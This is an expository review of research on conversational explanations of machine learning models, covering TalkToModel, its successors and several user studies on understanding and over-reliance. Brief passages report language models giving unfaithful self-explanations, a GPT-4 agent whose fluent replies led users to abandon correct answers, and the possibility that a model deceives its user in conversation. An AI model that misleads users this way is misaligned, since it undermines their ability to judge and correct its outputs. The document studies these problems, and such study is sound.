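# Interactive, Dialogue-Based Explanations for Users of Language Models

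## What Microsoft researchers asked for in 2024

Interpretability, or explainable AI, is machine learning research that tries to make the behavior of AI models understandable to people. Most of the explanations it has produced are static, such as a chart, a ranked list of inputs, or a short written reason that accompanies a prediction. An interactive explanation lets the user ask why a model gave a certain output, then follow up by asking what would have changed it or whether the same holds for similar cases. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made interactive explanations much easier to build because they take questions and reply in ordinary language.

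*Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) lists interactive explanations as one of three research priorities for the field. Its five authors, Chandan Singh, Jeevana Priya Inala, Michel Galley, Rich Caruana and Jianfeng Gao, all worked at Microsoft Research. The other two priorities are reliability and dataset explanation. Reliability is a concern because language models often give wrong explanations, and small changes in the wording of a request can change the answer. In dataset explanation, a language model searches data for patterns and describes them, perhaps as hypotheses for scientists to test.

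The paper discusses interactive explanations in one four-sentence paragraph. It notes that applications such as recommendation already use follow-up questions, points to TalkToModel, a system that lets people audit a model in conversation, and suggests that the same kind of dialogue could help with datasets. The paragraph does not propose a design or argue that a conversation explains better than a chart. Readers have to piece together the fuller case from earlier parts of the paper and the older work it relies on.

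### One refused loan, several explanations

A person who earns £30,000 a year applies for a loan, and the lender's automated model rejects the application. The case comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), but most of the numbers that follow are invented. In this example, the model scores each applicant out of 100, and the lender approves anyone who reaches 60. This applicant owes £12,000, has held the same job for two years, and scores 48.

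An explanation method computes something about why a model gave an output. The most common methods compute feature importance, a score for how much each input contributed to the prediction. Two popular ones, LIME and SHAP, run the model many times on altered versions of the application and record how the result changes. SHAP's figures add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. If the average is 62, SHAP might attribute −11 points to income, −6 to debt and +3 to the steady job. The applicant now knows that income lowered the score most, but not how much more income would have been enough.

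A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, usually the smallest found, that would alter the model's prediction. For example, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been £45,000 and everything else the same. Wachter and colleagues warn that the smallest change is not always the most useful, and recommend offering several. Paying off £8,000 of debt might also get the loan approved, and some people can manage that sooner than a 50% raise. They also stress that a counterfactual describes how the model depends on its inputs and requires no knowledge of causes in the world. An applicant who reaches £45,000 by changing employers also loses their two years in the job, so the model may still reject the new application.

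Other methods plot a curve showing how the prediction changes as one input moves across its range and the others stay at the applicant's own values. If *f* is the lender's model, the curve for income is *f*(income, £12,000 owed, 2 years in job). *midr* (2025), a paper on learning from black-box models, gives the general formula for this "ceteris paribus curve". Here the curve might rise slowly to 51 at £40,000, jump to 60 at £45,000 and then stay flat. The applicant would still be refused after a raise of £10,000, and a raise of £30,000 would help no more than one of £15,000. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting one such curve for every case in a dataset, because the older partial dependence plot shows only the average and can hide that income matters a great deal for some applicants and hardly at all for others.

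All of these methods can correctly explain the same refusal without answering the applicant's question. A practitioner who worked on a sales inventory tool had this problem with LIME. When LIME identified a garment's boot cut as the reason the garment would not sell, she wanted to know, "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?"

She was one of 20 design and user-experience practitioners at IBM whom Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed about their products for *Questioning the AI* (2020). The interviews used a question bank, a list of the questions people ask about an AI system. The researchers had sorted the questions into nine types and matched them to explanation methods. Six of the types concern how the model reaches its predictions.

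| Question type | The loan applicant's version | What can answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How | How does the model judge applications in general? | Feature importance over all applications, or a simplified set of rules |
| Why | Why did it turn me down? | Feature importance for this application |
| Why not | Why did it not approve me? | A counterfactual explanation |
| What if | What if I earned £5,000 more? | A curve for income |
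| How to be that | What would get me an approval? | A counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this | How much could change and leave me refused? | A rule or range within which the prediction holds |

The remaining types cover the training data, the output and the model's performance, which are mostly matters for documentation.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the bank reflects what designers at one company believed their users wanted. Of 170 user questions from the interviews, 46 fell outside the original types, including follow-ups to an earlier answer and requests to define a term. Users only have such questions once they have an answer to react to. In a later project, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), Liao, Pribić and colleagues asked nine doctors and research nurses what they would want to know from a model that predicts events such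 as unplanned hospitalization, and collected 54 questions. One participant, who had long experience with AI systems, came up with 12. She first asked why a patient was at risk, then what adjustment to the patient's care might help, and ended with which medical conditions the patients in the training data had. A designer could put all of that on one screen, but would have to guess it in advance.

### The case for conversation

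Singh and colleagues define interpretation as the extraction of relevant knowledge, and relevance depends on who is asking. A programmer may want help fitting generated code into a project, while a doctor may want to know whether to trust a diagnosis. Follow-up questions let users adapt the explanation to their needs without anyone having to identify those needs beforehand. The refused applicant can then ask about income, and a regulator looking at the same refusal can ask whether the applicant's address played any part.

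Their other argument is that interaction makes explanations easier to check, because it breaks an explanation into many separate calls to a language model that someone can audit independently. One call might select similar applications and another compare their outcomes, so an auditor can find a mistake in the selection that a page of fluent prose might hide. They do not discuss who would do this checking. A loan applicant probably won't, and a doctor in the middle of a shift may not have time, so developers and auditors seem likely to benefit most.

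The paper relies on one interview study, *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022), for evidence that people want such conversations. The study included 30-minute interviews with 26 practitioners who regularly used explanation methods. Fourteen were medical doctors who also did research and worked with models that diagnose disease, and 12 were policy researchers who studied financial decisions such as loan approvals. All had used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood the workings of any other method.

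These people did not dislike what they had. All of them valued getting some understanding of deep learning models, and 21 liked seeing whether an input pushed a prediction up or down. Their complaints were about what happened next:

- 25 disliked being unable to hold a conversation about the explanation, 24 being unable to follow up on it, and 23 being unable to ask a question of their own.
- 24 disliked having no way to tell how accurate the explanation was.
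- 21 disliked the lack of explanations for subgroups, as opposed to single cases.

When asked what would make explanations usable in their daily work, 24 researchers brought up interactive dialogue unprompted, and 25 wanted it in the end. Many pictured treating the model like a colleague who has to justify a decision. Twenty-four didn't want to have to write commands, 24 wanted each reply to describe how accurate the explanation was, 23 wanted the system to remember the context, and 21 wanted answers in real time. Only 17 wanted the system to choose the explanation method for them.

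The numbers are lopsided enough that the preference itself is hard to doubt, at least for this group. It is a narrow group: experienced users of explanation software, with nobody in the position of the refused applicant. Three of the five authors, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Dylan Slack and Sameer Singh, went on to build TalkToModel, so they had a stake in the idea. (Sameer Singh, of the University of California, Irvine, is not the Chandan Singh of the Microsoft paper.)

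The Microsoft researchers also leave out half of the result they cite. The interviewees wanted to know whether an explanation was correct almost as much as they wanted to discuss it; one said, "I constantly struggle with worrying about using an incorrect explanation." Conversation alone does not help with that. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that existing explanation methods can return different results when rerun on the same case, and that a dialogue system built on them would have the same problem.

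### Explanations that are wrong

Singh and colleagues list hallucination, meaning incorrect or baseless explanations, as the foremost challenge for their program, and they call reliability the bottleneck for every explanation a language model gives. Free-form language can easily depart from the evidence, and a hallucinated explanation may mislead the person who relies on it. They suggest partial remedies, such as having the model retrieve documents that a reader can inspect, or having it check its own earlier statements.

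An explanation can also be true about the world but wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), one of the studies the Microsoft researchers cite on this point, gives an example. GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. Anyone reading this would expect it to answer "yes" for pork belly too, but it answered "no".

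Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a test. People read a model's explanation and inferred from it how the model would answer related questions, and the researchers counted how often those inferences matched the model's real answers. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they matched about 80% of the time on yes/no questions, where guessing would be right half the time. Those models are several generations old, so the figure may not hold for current ones. The more durable finding may be that the match rate did not correlate with plausibility, which is how factually correct and coherent people judge an explanation to be. If that finding holds, training a model to produce explanations that people approve of will not necessarily make the explanations more faithful.

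Singh and colleagues think the ideal way to test an explanation is to use it in a real setting and measure whether people achieve a better outcome. For the loan applicant using an interactive system, that might be a successful second application or a well-founded appeal. They write that collecting people's opinions of explanations is "not particularly useful", because approval may not translate into improvement. Hong and Roth (2026) have since measured this gap in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* When 28 people were given GPT-4's explanations, their confidence in predicting its answers rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%.

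By the same standard, the interview study is weak support for the proposal, because it recorded what practitioners said they would like and did not test a working system with them.

*Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, a revised version of the Microsoft paper submitted to a journal, still favors outcome studies but acknowledges that they take a lot of work and that an explanation that helps in one context may fail in another. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of the Microsoft paper's five authors, designs statistical tools for AI agents to read. It replaces human experiments with tests in which a language model answers questions about a fitted model from its text description. These tests take much less work, but a high score is no evidence that a person would understand the same description.

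### The loan model or the language model

A conversation about "the model" can concern two different objects. The lender's model is a small prediction model that turns a few inputs into a score. An explanation method can rerun it thousands of times, and a language model then only has to interpret the user's question, choose a method and word the reply. This conversational layer may garble the method's output, but the output exists separately, so someone can compare the reply with it. Whether the reply preserves that output is best called response-to-tool faithfulness. This is narrower than faithfulness, because a reply can report SHAP's figures accurately even when those figures misrepresent the lender's model.

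Explanation is harder when the user wants to understand the language model itself. When a user asks GPT-4 why it gave an answer, the reply comes from the same network that produced the answer, with no separate computation behind it, which is how the BLT explanation came about. Methods exist for examining a language model from outside or within, but Singh and colleagues note that the models are enormous and that companies often give access only through a text interface, which rules out any method that needs the model's internals.

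Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue at greater length for this harder kind of conversation in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They want the language model to act like a teacher, keeping track of what the user knows and volunteering clarifications over many turns. They acknowledge that a conversation may miss important behavior, particularly if the model deceives its user, and they think direct inspection of the model's internals may be better for high-stakes safety work. A conversation also leaves nothing for other people to examine unless the model writes a summary at the end, as they propose.

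The 2024 paper covers explanations of both language models and prediction models, and does not always distinguish between them. Its opening examples are questions to a language model about that model's own answers, such as why it did not choose option (A). But TalkToModel, its main example of interactive explanation, explains prediction models, like the lender's, and not language models, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote.

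## TalkToModel and the systems that followed its design

TalkToModel answers questions about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as the lender's model. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (2022), Slack, Krishna and colleagues wanted to spare users the work of choosing an explanation method and interpreting its output. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in July 2023. The system uses a language model only to translate the user's question into commands. Ordinary software then runs the commands and presents the results in prewritten sentences.

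### From question to command and back

TalkToModel translates a question about which three features matter most for people over 35 into the command `filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`. Slack and colleagues kept the commands close to English because language models translate into that format more accurately than into ordinary programming code. The rules for valid commands depend on the dataset, so if a table has only the columns age and income, a command can name only those two.

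To train the translator, or parser, the researchers wrote 687 pairs of questions and commands with blanks for column names and values. Software fills in the blanks from the user's table, typically producing 20,000 to 40,000 examples. The parser is T5, a small language model by today's standards.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate. TalkToModel sets the probability of every token that would break the rules for commands to zero. For instance, only a number from the user's question can follow `filter age greater than`. The resulting command will always run, but it may be the wrong one, in which case the user gets a fluent answer to a question they did not ask.

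For feature importance, the software runs SHAP and four versions of LIME and keeps whichever explanation looks most faithful to the model. It adds random noise to the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves. For a model *f* and a case *x*:

Fudge(*k*) = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with noise on the top *k* features)|

Faithfulness score = Fudge(1) + Fudge(2) + … + Fudge(*K*)

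*K* is half the number of features, or 4 for the diabetes data. Each average is taken over 10,000 random draws. If an explanation has picked out the features that matter, adding noise to them should change the prediction a lot. When two scores are within 0.01 of each other, the software selects the explanation that changes less when the case changes slightly.

On a separate benchmark, the explanations TalkToModel chose scored 0.107 for the diabetes data, against 0.083 for SHAP alone and 0.072 for the best version of LIME. But the benchmark, like TalkToModel's selection test, works by perturbing the top-ranked features, so explanations that win one should do well on the other. The result suggests that TalkToModel picks the better of the available explanations, but does not establish that the chosen explanation is accurate.

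### The diabetes conversation

The paper's main example concerns a model that predicts diabetes. It prints the conversation without the underlying commands, but its list of operations shows what each request needs. In simplified notation:

| Request | Commands | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions for patients over 30 | `filter age > 30`, `predict` | Diabetes for 53.2% |
| The same, with body mass index (BMI) raised by 10 | `filter age > 30`, `change bmi +10`, `predict` | Diabetes for 69.9% |
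| How much BMI matters for this group | `previous filter`, `important bmi` | Average rank of 2.86 out of 8 |
| Which two features matter more | `previous filter`, `topk 2` | Glucose and family history |
| Where the model tends to be wrong | `previous filter`, `mistakes` | Three rules describing groups with many errors |

The user sends the first two requests in one message. The later ones use `previous filter`, which searches back through the conversation for the last group the user asked about. If it finds another `previous filter`, it continues back until it reaches `age > 30`. It retrieves the group but not the change to BMI, so the importance ranking is for the patients with their original BMI values.

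The jump from 53.2% to 69.9% is a change in the model's output, not an estimate of how weight gain would affect these patients. Each reply also restates the group and any change made to it, so an attentive user can notice when the system has misread a question. Replies about errors also give sample sizes. For example, according to one rule, the model is wrong 100% of the time for a group of only two people.

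### Parsing accuracy and the user study

To test the parser, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and paid crowd workers to reword them. The largest T5 produced exactly the right command for 63.5% of questions about German credit applicants, 66.4% about criminal reoffending and 76.8% about diabetes. Accuracy fell to 44.6%, 24.1% and 51.2%, in the same order, on questions that required a combination of commands missing from its training examples.

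The researchers also checked the command language against the question bank from the IBM interviews and found that it could express 30 of the 31 core questions. This check tested whether a suitable command exists, but not whether the parser will find it. Some of the matches are loose. A question about why the model did not give a certain prediction is matched to feature importance, though a refused applicant would probably learn more from a counterfactual explanation.

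The user study compared TalkToModel with a dashboard, a point-and-click display of similar explanation methods. The participants were 45 health workers, nearly all without machine learning experience, and 13 people with graduate-level training in the subject. With each tool, everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a given patient. They could also answer that they couldn't tell.

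| | Health workers: dashboard | Health workers: TalkToModel | ML-trained: dashboard | ML-trained: TalkToModel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |

If unanswered questions count as failures, the health workers got about 49% right with the dashboard and 79% with TalkToModel. The median time per question fell from 158.8 seconds to 76.3.

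Preferences were less uniform. More than 80% of each group found TalkToModel easier, but only 54% of the machine learning group (seven of 13 people) said they would be more likely to use it in future, compared with 73% of the health workers. One participant in the machine learning group wrote, "I would almost always rather look at the data myself."

These large differences show that people find a fact about a model faster and more reliably by asking for it. Nearly half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the top features for a single patient, which took several steps to look up. Every question in the study had one correct answer that the software could return directly, and nobody had to make a diagnosis or spot a bad prediction.

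Slack and colleagues also report that the conversational side of the system failed on only six of more than 1,000 messages, which is hard to reconcile with a parser that got almost a quarter of the diabetes test questions wrong. The study's questions may have been easier to parse, or some misread questions may have produced plausible answers and nobody counted them as failures.

### Adapting the design to language models

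TalkToModel cannot explain a model that takes text as input, because it filters data by columns such as age, which text does not have. *InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the system for relatives of BERT, an early kind of language model that researchers usually train to classify text. The three example models labeled lines of dialogue, answered yes/no questions and detected offensive tweets. New commands scored the importance of each word, rewrote a text to change the prediction, and found similar training examples. InterroLang could also ask the user for clarification when a request was ambiguous or did not specify a text.

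It also added prose explanations, which weakened one of TalkToModel's safeguards. A separate language model wrote them without access to what the classifier had computed, so it could offer a plausible reason for a prediction, but not necessarily the real one.

Ten students who worked at the researchers' institute tried InterroLang. They rated prose reasons as helpful 62.5% of the time and counterfactual explanations, which often failed to flip the prediction, 27% of the time. In a second test, six people, four of whom had co-written the paper, used explanations to guess what the classifier had predicted. They were right 94.7% of the time with prose reasons and 84% to 91% with the other types. A reason written to justify a prediction can easily give it away, so this is weak evidence that the prose explained anything. When participants rated a counterfactual as helpful, they guessed correctly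 80% of the time, slightly less than the 85% for counterfactuals overall.

People looked at about four explanations before guessing, and the paper concludes from this that a dialogue works better than a single explanation. But the experiment had no comparison group that received only one.

*LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) went further by using a single language model to answer questions, parse the user's requests and explain its own answers. A question might be whether a claim about COVID-19 is true. Some explanations come from methods that examine the network's internals to score each word. For others, the system prompts the model to give its reasons. The paper says self-explanation is crucial for faithfulness, but the BLT example shows why using the same network doesn't guarantee faithful explanations.

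LLMCheckup's clearest advance was in parsing. It first shows the model every available command and asks which one fits, then asks for details such as the case number. With the largest model, this raised accuracy on 119 test questions from 67.2% under the older method to 88.2%. The system also suggests follow-up questions and offers tutorials that adapt the description of a method, but not the explanations themselves, to the user's level of expertise. The paper leaves user studies to future work, so it has no evidence on whether the tutorials help.

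Most of the same team then built *CoXQL* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024), a larger parsing test with 1,179 questions and 31 types of request. The best model reached 93.8% when software checked each command against the expected format. Requests with several details remained difficult. The paper shows several models' attempts at "Top 3 important features for id 3!", all wrong. CoXQL leaves out messages that combine operations, so it could not test models on the message that opens the diabetes conversation.

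### SimXAI replaces the conversational layer

By late 2026, ordinary language models could do most of this without special training. Many support tool calling, which lets them have outside software run a function and then use the result. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one such model, with 8 billion parameters, to replace TalkToModel's parser, dialogue rules and templates without changing the explanation methods.

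The language model receives the question, the conversation so far, and descriptions of 11 functions based on the IBM question bank. If a function is needed, the model selects one, fills in the details from earlier messages, and prompts the user for any that are still missing. The software then runs the function, and the language model writes the reply. Adding a new kind of explanation requires a function and a description of it, but no new training examples.

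The benefit is clearest in follow-up questions. Suppose a user asks what the model would predict if a patient's glucose were 50, and then if "it" were 105. For the second question, TalkToModel leaves glucose at 50, sets BMI to 105, and predicts diabetes, while SimXAI changes glucose to 105 and predicts no diabetes.

Nguyen and colleagues had 30 laypeople use both versions to answer questions about the diabetes data and model, including follow-ups like this one.

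| | TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, of questions answered | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Turns per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| Average time in conversation | 7.4 minutes | 5.8 minutes |

Eighty percent of participants preferred SimXAI. Both versions used the same data, prediction model and explanation methods, so the improvement must come from the conversational layer. The study cannot separate the effect of the new design from that of the newer, larger language model behind it.

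TalkToModel's 59.0% is also far below the 91.8% that health workers achieved with it in the original study. The new study had different participants and questions, and deliberately included questions that depend on context. The parser may also have lowered the score. The code that Slack and colleagues released uses the smallest T5 by default, which parsed 66.8% of diabetes questions correctly, compared with 76.8% for the largest. Nguyen and colleagues write that they followed the original configuration, but do not give the model's size. SimXAI is probably an improvement, but the gap of 33 percentage points may overstate its advantage over TalkToModel at its best.

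### What a faithful reply can still get wrong

SimXAI's language model writes the replies, so it can misreport the results. To measure response-to-tool faithfulness, Nguyen and colleagues wrote out the correct function output for 71 questions and judged whether each reply preserved it without adding unsupported claims. In their test, 93.6% of replies about a sentiment classifier passed, as did 91.5% of replies about a model that predicts heart rate. If errors occurred independently at the implied rates, 48% to 59% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one. Many of these errors may be minor, given how well participants did in the user study, but users can't easily tell which replies are affected.

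Templates largely avoid this problem because they copy the figures into fixed sentences. The Explainability Assistant in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) combines templates with a modern language model. The language model chooses the functions but never receives the results, which go straight into the templates. This design is mainly meant to keep patient records away from outside companies, but it also prevents the language model from altering a result. The drawback is that the language model cannot discuss what a result means.

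This arrangement also does not prevent mistakes in choosing the function. Six language models tested on 343 requests handled between 72% and 90% of them correctly. When a user did not say which patient they meant, two of the models sometimes picked patient 0 or 1 without mentioning it. The template would then report accurate figures for the wrong person. Barbu and colleagues also ran a small comparison of the chatbot with a dashboard, and the five participants whose answers they kept had no clear preference. When asked to describe the prediction model, one of the five described the chatbot's language model instead.

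TalkToModel made the same kind of error when it mixed up glucose and BMI. Its reply correctly reported the prediction for a glucose level of 50 and a BMI of 105, so it would pass a test of response-to-tool faithfulness. An accurate report of misleading SHAP figures would also pass. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not test the explanation methods themselves.

People may read too much into an explanation even when the method is sound and the reply accurate. For example, the −6 points that SHAP attributed to the loan applicant's debt do not mean that paying off the debt would add six points. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine learning training about a model that scored credit applications. Four made this kind of inference from feature importance. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual explanation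 were the most important, and all nine tried to judge importance from curves like the one for the applicant's income.

The participants then used a tool-calling system that answered their questions with the appropriate explanation. The system often failed to correct the misunderstanding because it never told them what was wrong with their earlier interpretation. One participant read the feature importance scores and still believed that the features in the counterfactual mattered most.

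Xuan and colleagues' remedy, Explanation Navigator, checks whether the explanation on screen can answer the user's question. If it cannot, the system tells the user why and then provides one that can. In an online study with 316 people, the system significantly improved participants' ability to recognize conclusions that feature importance scores and curves do not support.

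## Experiments on whether conversation improves understanding and decisions

The TalkToModel and SimXAI studies measured how well people could look up facts about a prediction model, but did not test whether this helped them make better decisions, especially when the model is wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with a task in which following the AI was usually, but not always, the right choice.

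### Loan decisions with an AI that is sometimes wrong

The 306 participants, all online crowd workers, acted as lenders. Each judged whether ten applicants were creditworthy, using 11 features such as income and credit history. After each judgment, they saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. The AI was right about seven of the ten applicants. In a pilot study, people working without the AI got about 60% right.

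Five groups of 61 or 62 people received the same predictions. One group got no explanations, and another got a dashboard with five explanation methods, including SHAP and counterfactual explanations. Two groups used the same methods through a scripted conversation, mostly by clicking buttons. For one of these groups, the script also compared the explanations with the features the user had named as most important. The last group could type any question to an agent built on GPT-4, which ran the methods and explained the results.

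Over-reliance means following an AI's advice when it is wrong. He and colleagues measured it with a self-reliance score:

Self-reliance = correct first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers that met wrong advice

A score of 1 means a person never gave up a correct answer because of the AI, and 0 means they always did. A companion score measures how often people with a wrong first answer switched when the AI was right.

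| Support | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to the correct answer when the AI was right | Overall accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanations | 0.57 | 0.35 | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 0.29 | 0.50 | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted conversation | 0.23 | 0.60 | 67% | 52 min |
| Scripted, with feedback on the user's reasons | 0.26 | 0.52 | 64% | 45 min |
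| GPT-4 agent | 0.11 | 0.48 | 63% | 62 min |

When the AI disagreed, people who started with the right answer kept it a little more than half the time without explanations, less than a third of the time with the dashboard, and about one time in nine with the agent. These are averages of individual scores, each based on at most three decisions.

All four groups with explanations scored significantly lower than the group without them, and agent users scored significantly lower than dashboard users. The difference between the dashboard and the scripted conversation could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that explanations increased over-reliance, but weaker evidence that conversation made it worse.

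Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People with explanations accepted more bad advice but also tended to accept more good advice, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Someone who always copied the AI would have scored 70%, higher than the average in any group. Over-reliance did little harm in this task, but it would do far more if the human's main job were to catch the AI's mistakes.

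To test whether participants could identify the model's important features, the researchers asked them to name the three features that had most influenced their own decision and compared these with SHAP's ranking. The agent's users also matched the ranking significantly less well than users of the dashboard or either scripted conversation. This is an imperfect test of understanding, because a person might know what the model relies on and disagree with it.

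Self-rated understanding of the AI did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted conversations, although He and colleagues write in their abstract that conversation led to a better understanding than the dashboard did. In their results section, they report that the hypothesis was not supported. They had preregistered their hypotheses for the first four groups, committing to them before collecting data. They added the agent group later as a follow-up, so its striking result needs replication.

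### Why the agent's users gave up correct answers

He and colleagues suggest that the over-reliance came from the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a system better than they do. A fluent explanation might make the AI's reasoning seem clear and leave the user with no reason to doubt it. The experiment did not measure this illusion. To test this idea, the researchers would have had to compare how well each person thought they understood the model with how well they did, and show that the gap predicted over-reliance.

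The exploratory analysis gives some support to the idea that false understanding made people worse at resisting the model's mistakes. People who rated the explanations as more useful tended to have lower self-reliance scores (a correlation of −0.30). But the correlation was just as strong for people whose important features matched SHAP's ranking, who also tended to have lower scores. If false understanding were the whole problem, people who knew more about the model should have resisted its mistakes better.

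The agent may also have acted as a second adviser. Users sometimes asked for its opinion, such as by asking "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" If it defended the prediction in reply, it would have made the AI's case look stronger. The style of its replies could matter too, because users can mistake fluent or lengthy text for accurate text, as *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) notes.

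Written explanations do not always increase over-reliance this much. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations raised appropriate reliance, meaning following good advice and rejecting bad advice, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. However, there was no sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

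### Talking to a human expert

An earlier experiment found clear benefits from conversation, but a human expert provided the answers. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) studied 120 students and staff at a university in Singapore. Participants looked at explanations of three models that identify objects in pictures. Some saw explanations from LIME, and others saw explanations from Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the parts of a picture that mattered most. For each of five pictures, all three models gave the same answer and only the explanations differed. Participants had to choose the model that would be most accurate on new pictures.

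Half of the participants then spent 15 minutes reading about the explanations. The others discussed the explanations with what they thought was a chatbot, while a machine learning expert typed the replies. Afterward, everyone retook the same test.

| Explanation method | Activity | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | Conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME | Reading | 37% | 40% |
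| Grad-CAM | Conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM | Reading | 81% | 79% |

Guessing would give 33%, so people with LIME had started out with little idea of how to use the explanations.

The transcripts suggest that conversation helped because an expert could correct misunderstandings as soon as they came up, including some that a written guide would probably not have covered. Participants asked 397 questions, of which 180 were about basic concepts in machine learning or explanation methods and only 16 were about how to read the diagrams. Several people thought the heatmap showed the animals' body heat, and one asked how the system could measure heat from a photograph. The researchers say they often could not have predicted such questions.

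The researchers had chosen pictures for which the most accurate model also had the most reasonable explanation, so the test favored people who trusted reasonable-looking explanations. Trust in the explanation methods rose by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after a conversation. The experiment did not test whether people would also trust a reasonable-looking explanation of a wrong prediction, the situation that caused problems in the loan experiment.

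In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the expert with a language model that can also process images. They trained it on conversations it had generated, after a second model removed statements it judged false. This filter was right about 79.5% of the time. Sixty new participants talked to the trained model, talked to the original version, or read alone. Those who used the trained model improved most at choosing between the classifiers. The result suggests that software can provide some of the expert's benefit, but with four explanation methods and three groups, each combination had only five people.

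### Finding the errors in a bike-rental model

Text that does not answer readers' questions is a weak comparison for conversation. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, made a stronger comparison by giving one group an assistant built on an OpenAI language model and the other a set of written questions and answers on the same topics, drawn partly from questions people had asked in earlier testing.

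The 42 participants predicted hourly bike rentals with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately weakened by training it on too little data. Some of its errors were easy to spot, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. All participants could see charts of how each feature affected the prediction. They practiced on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and saw the true number of rentals after each one. The researchers then removed the assistant and the written answers and tested what people had learned.

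| | Assistant | Written questions and answers | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average prediction error (rentals) | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model alone |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% correct | 47% correct | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about where it goes wrong | 34% correct | 31% correct | 17% by guessing |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. Both groups made better predictions than the model, but common sense about cycling or the feedback during practice may explain this. The study had no group without help, so it cannot separate these causes.

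Kruschel and colleagues' results make a very large advantage for the assistant unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. Based on the test statistics they report, the assistant's true effect on understanding could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 percentage points worse to 15 points better. With around 21 people per group, a study can reliably detect only a large effect, close to 0.9 standard deviations. Kruschel and colleagues write that they would not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, because the differences they observed were small, but that claim is too strong given this uncertainty.

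Participants also made only modest use of the help available. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of offering people an assistant than about the effect of a long conversation with it. The researchers describe these results as preliminary and plan a full study that includes a group without assistance.

### Correcting what people read into an explanation

People can misunderstand an explanation without knowing they have anything to ask about. In the nine interviews that led to Explanation Navigator, Xuan and colleagues found that neither an ordinary chatbot nor a dashboard with all the explanations side by side reliably corrected such mistakes. One participant judged which features mattered most from the shape of their curves. When the feature importance chart seemed to match this judgment, the participant took the match as confirmation that curves can be read that way.

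Explanation Navigator detects these mistakes using a stored description of what each explanation method is for, how it works and what it cannot show. A language model compares the user's question with the description of the explanation on screen. For example, if a user looking at a curve asks which feature mattered most, the system replies that the curve varies one feature at a time and so cannot rank them, then shows a feature importance chart. Xuan and colleagues based this approach on learning research, which has found that people revise a false belief more readily when they are told why it is wrong and offered a better alternative.

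In the main trial, 316 people saw either feature importance scores or curves for two sample credit applicants. Some saw only the explanation and a short note about it. Others used a restricted chatbot that told them what the explanation could not show, and the rest used the full system, which also supplied an explanation that could answer the question. The researchers then took the chatbots away and asked everyone ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation contained the answers to four of these questions. The other six were out of scope, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation."

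| | Explanation only | Limits stated | Explanation Navigator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature importance, all ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Feature importance, out-of-scope questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, all ten questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| Curves, out-of-scope questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The totals for feature importance do not quite match the paper's separate scores for the two kinds of question, which give totals of 44.3% with the explanation only and 71.6% with Explanation Navigator. The improvement is about 27 points either way.

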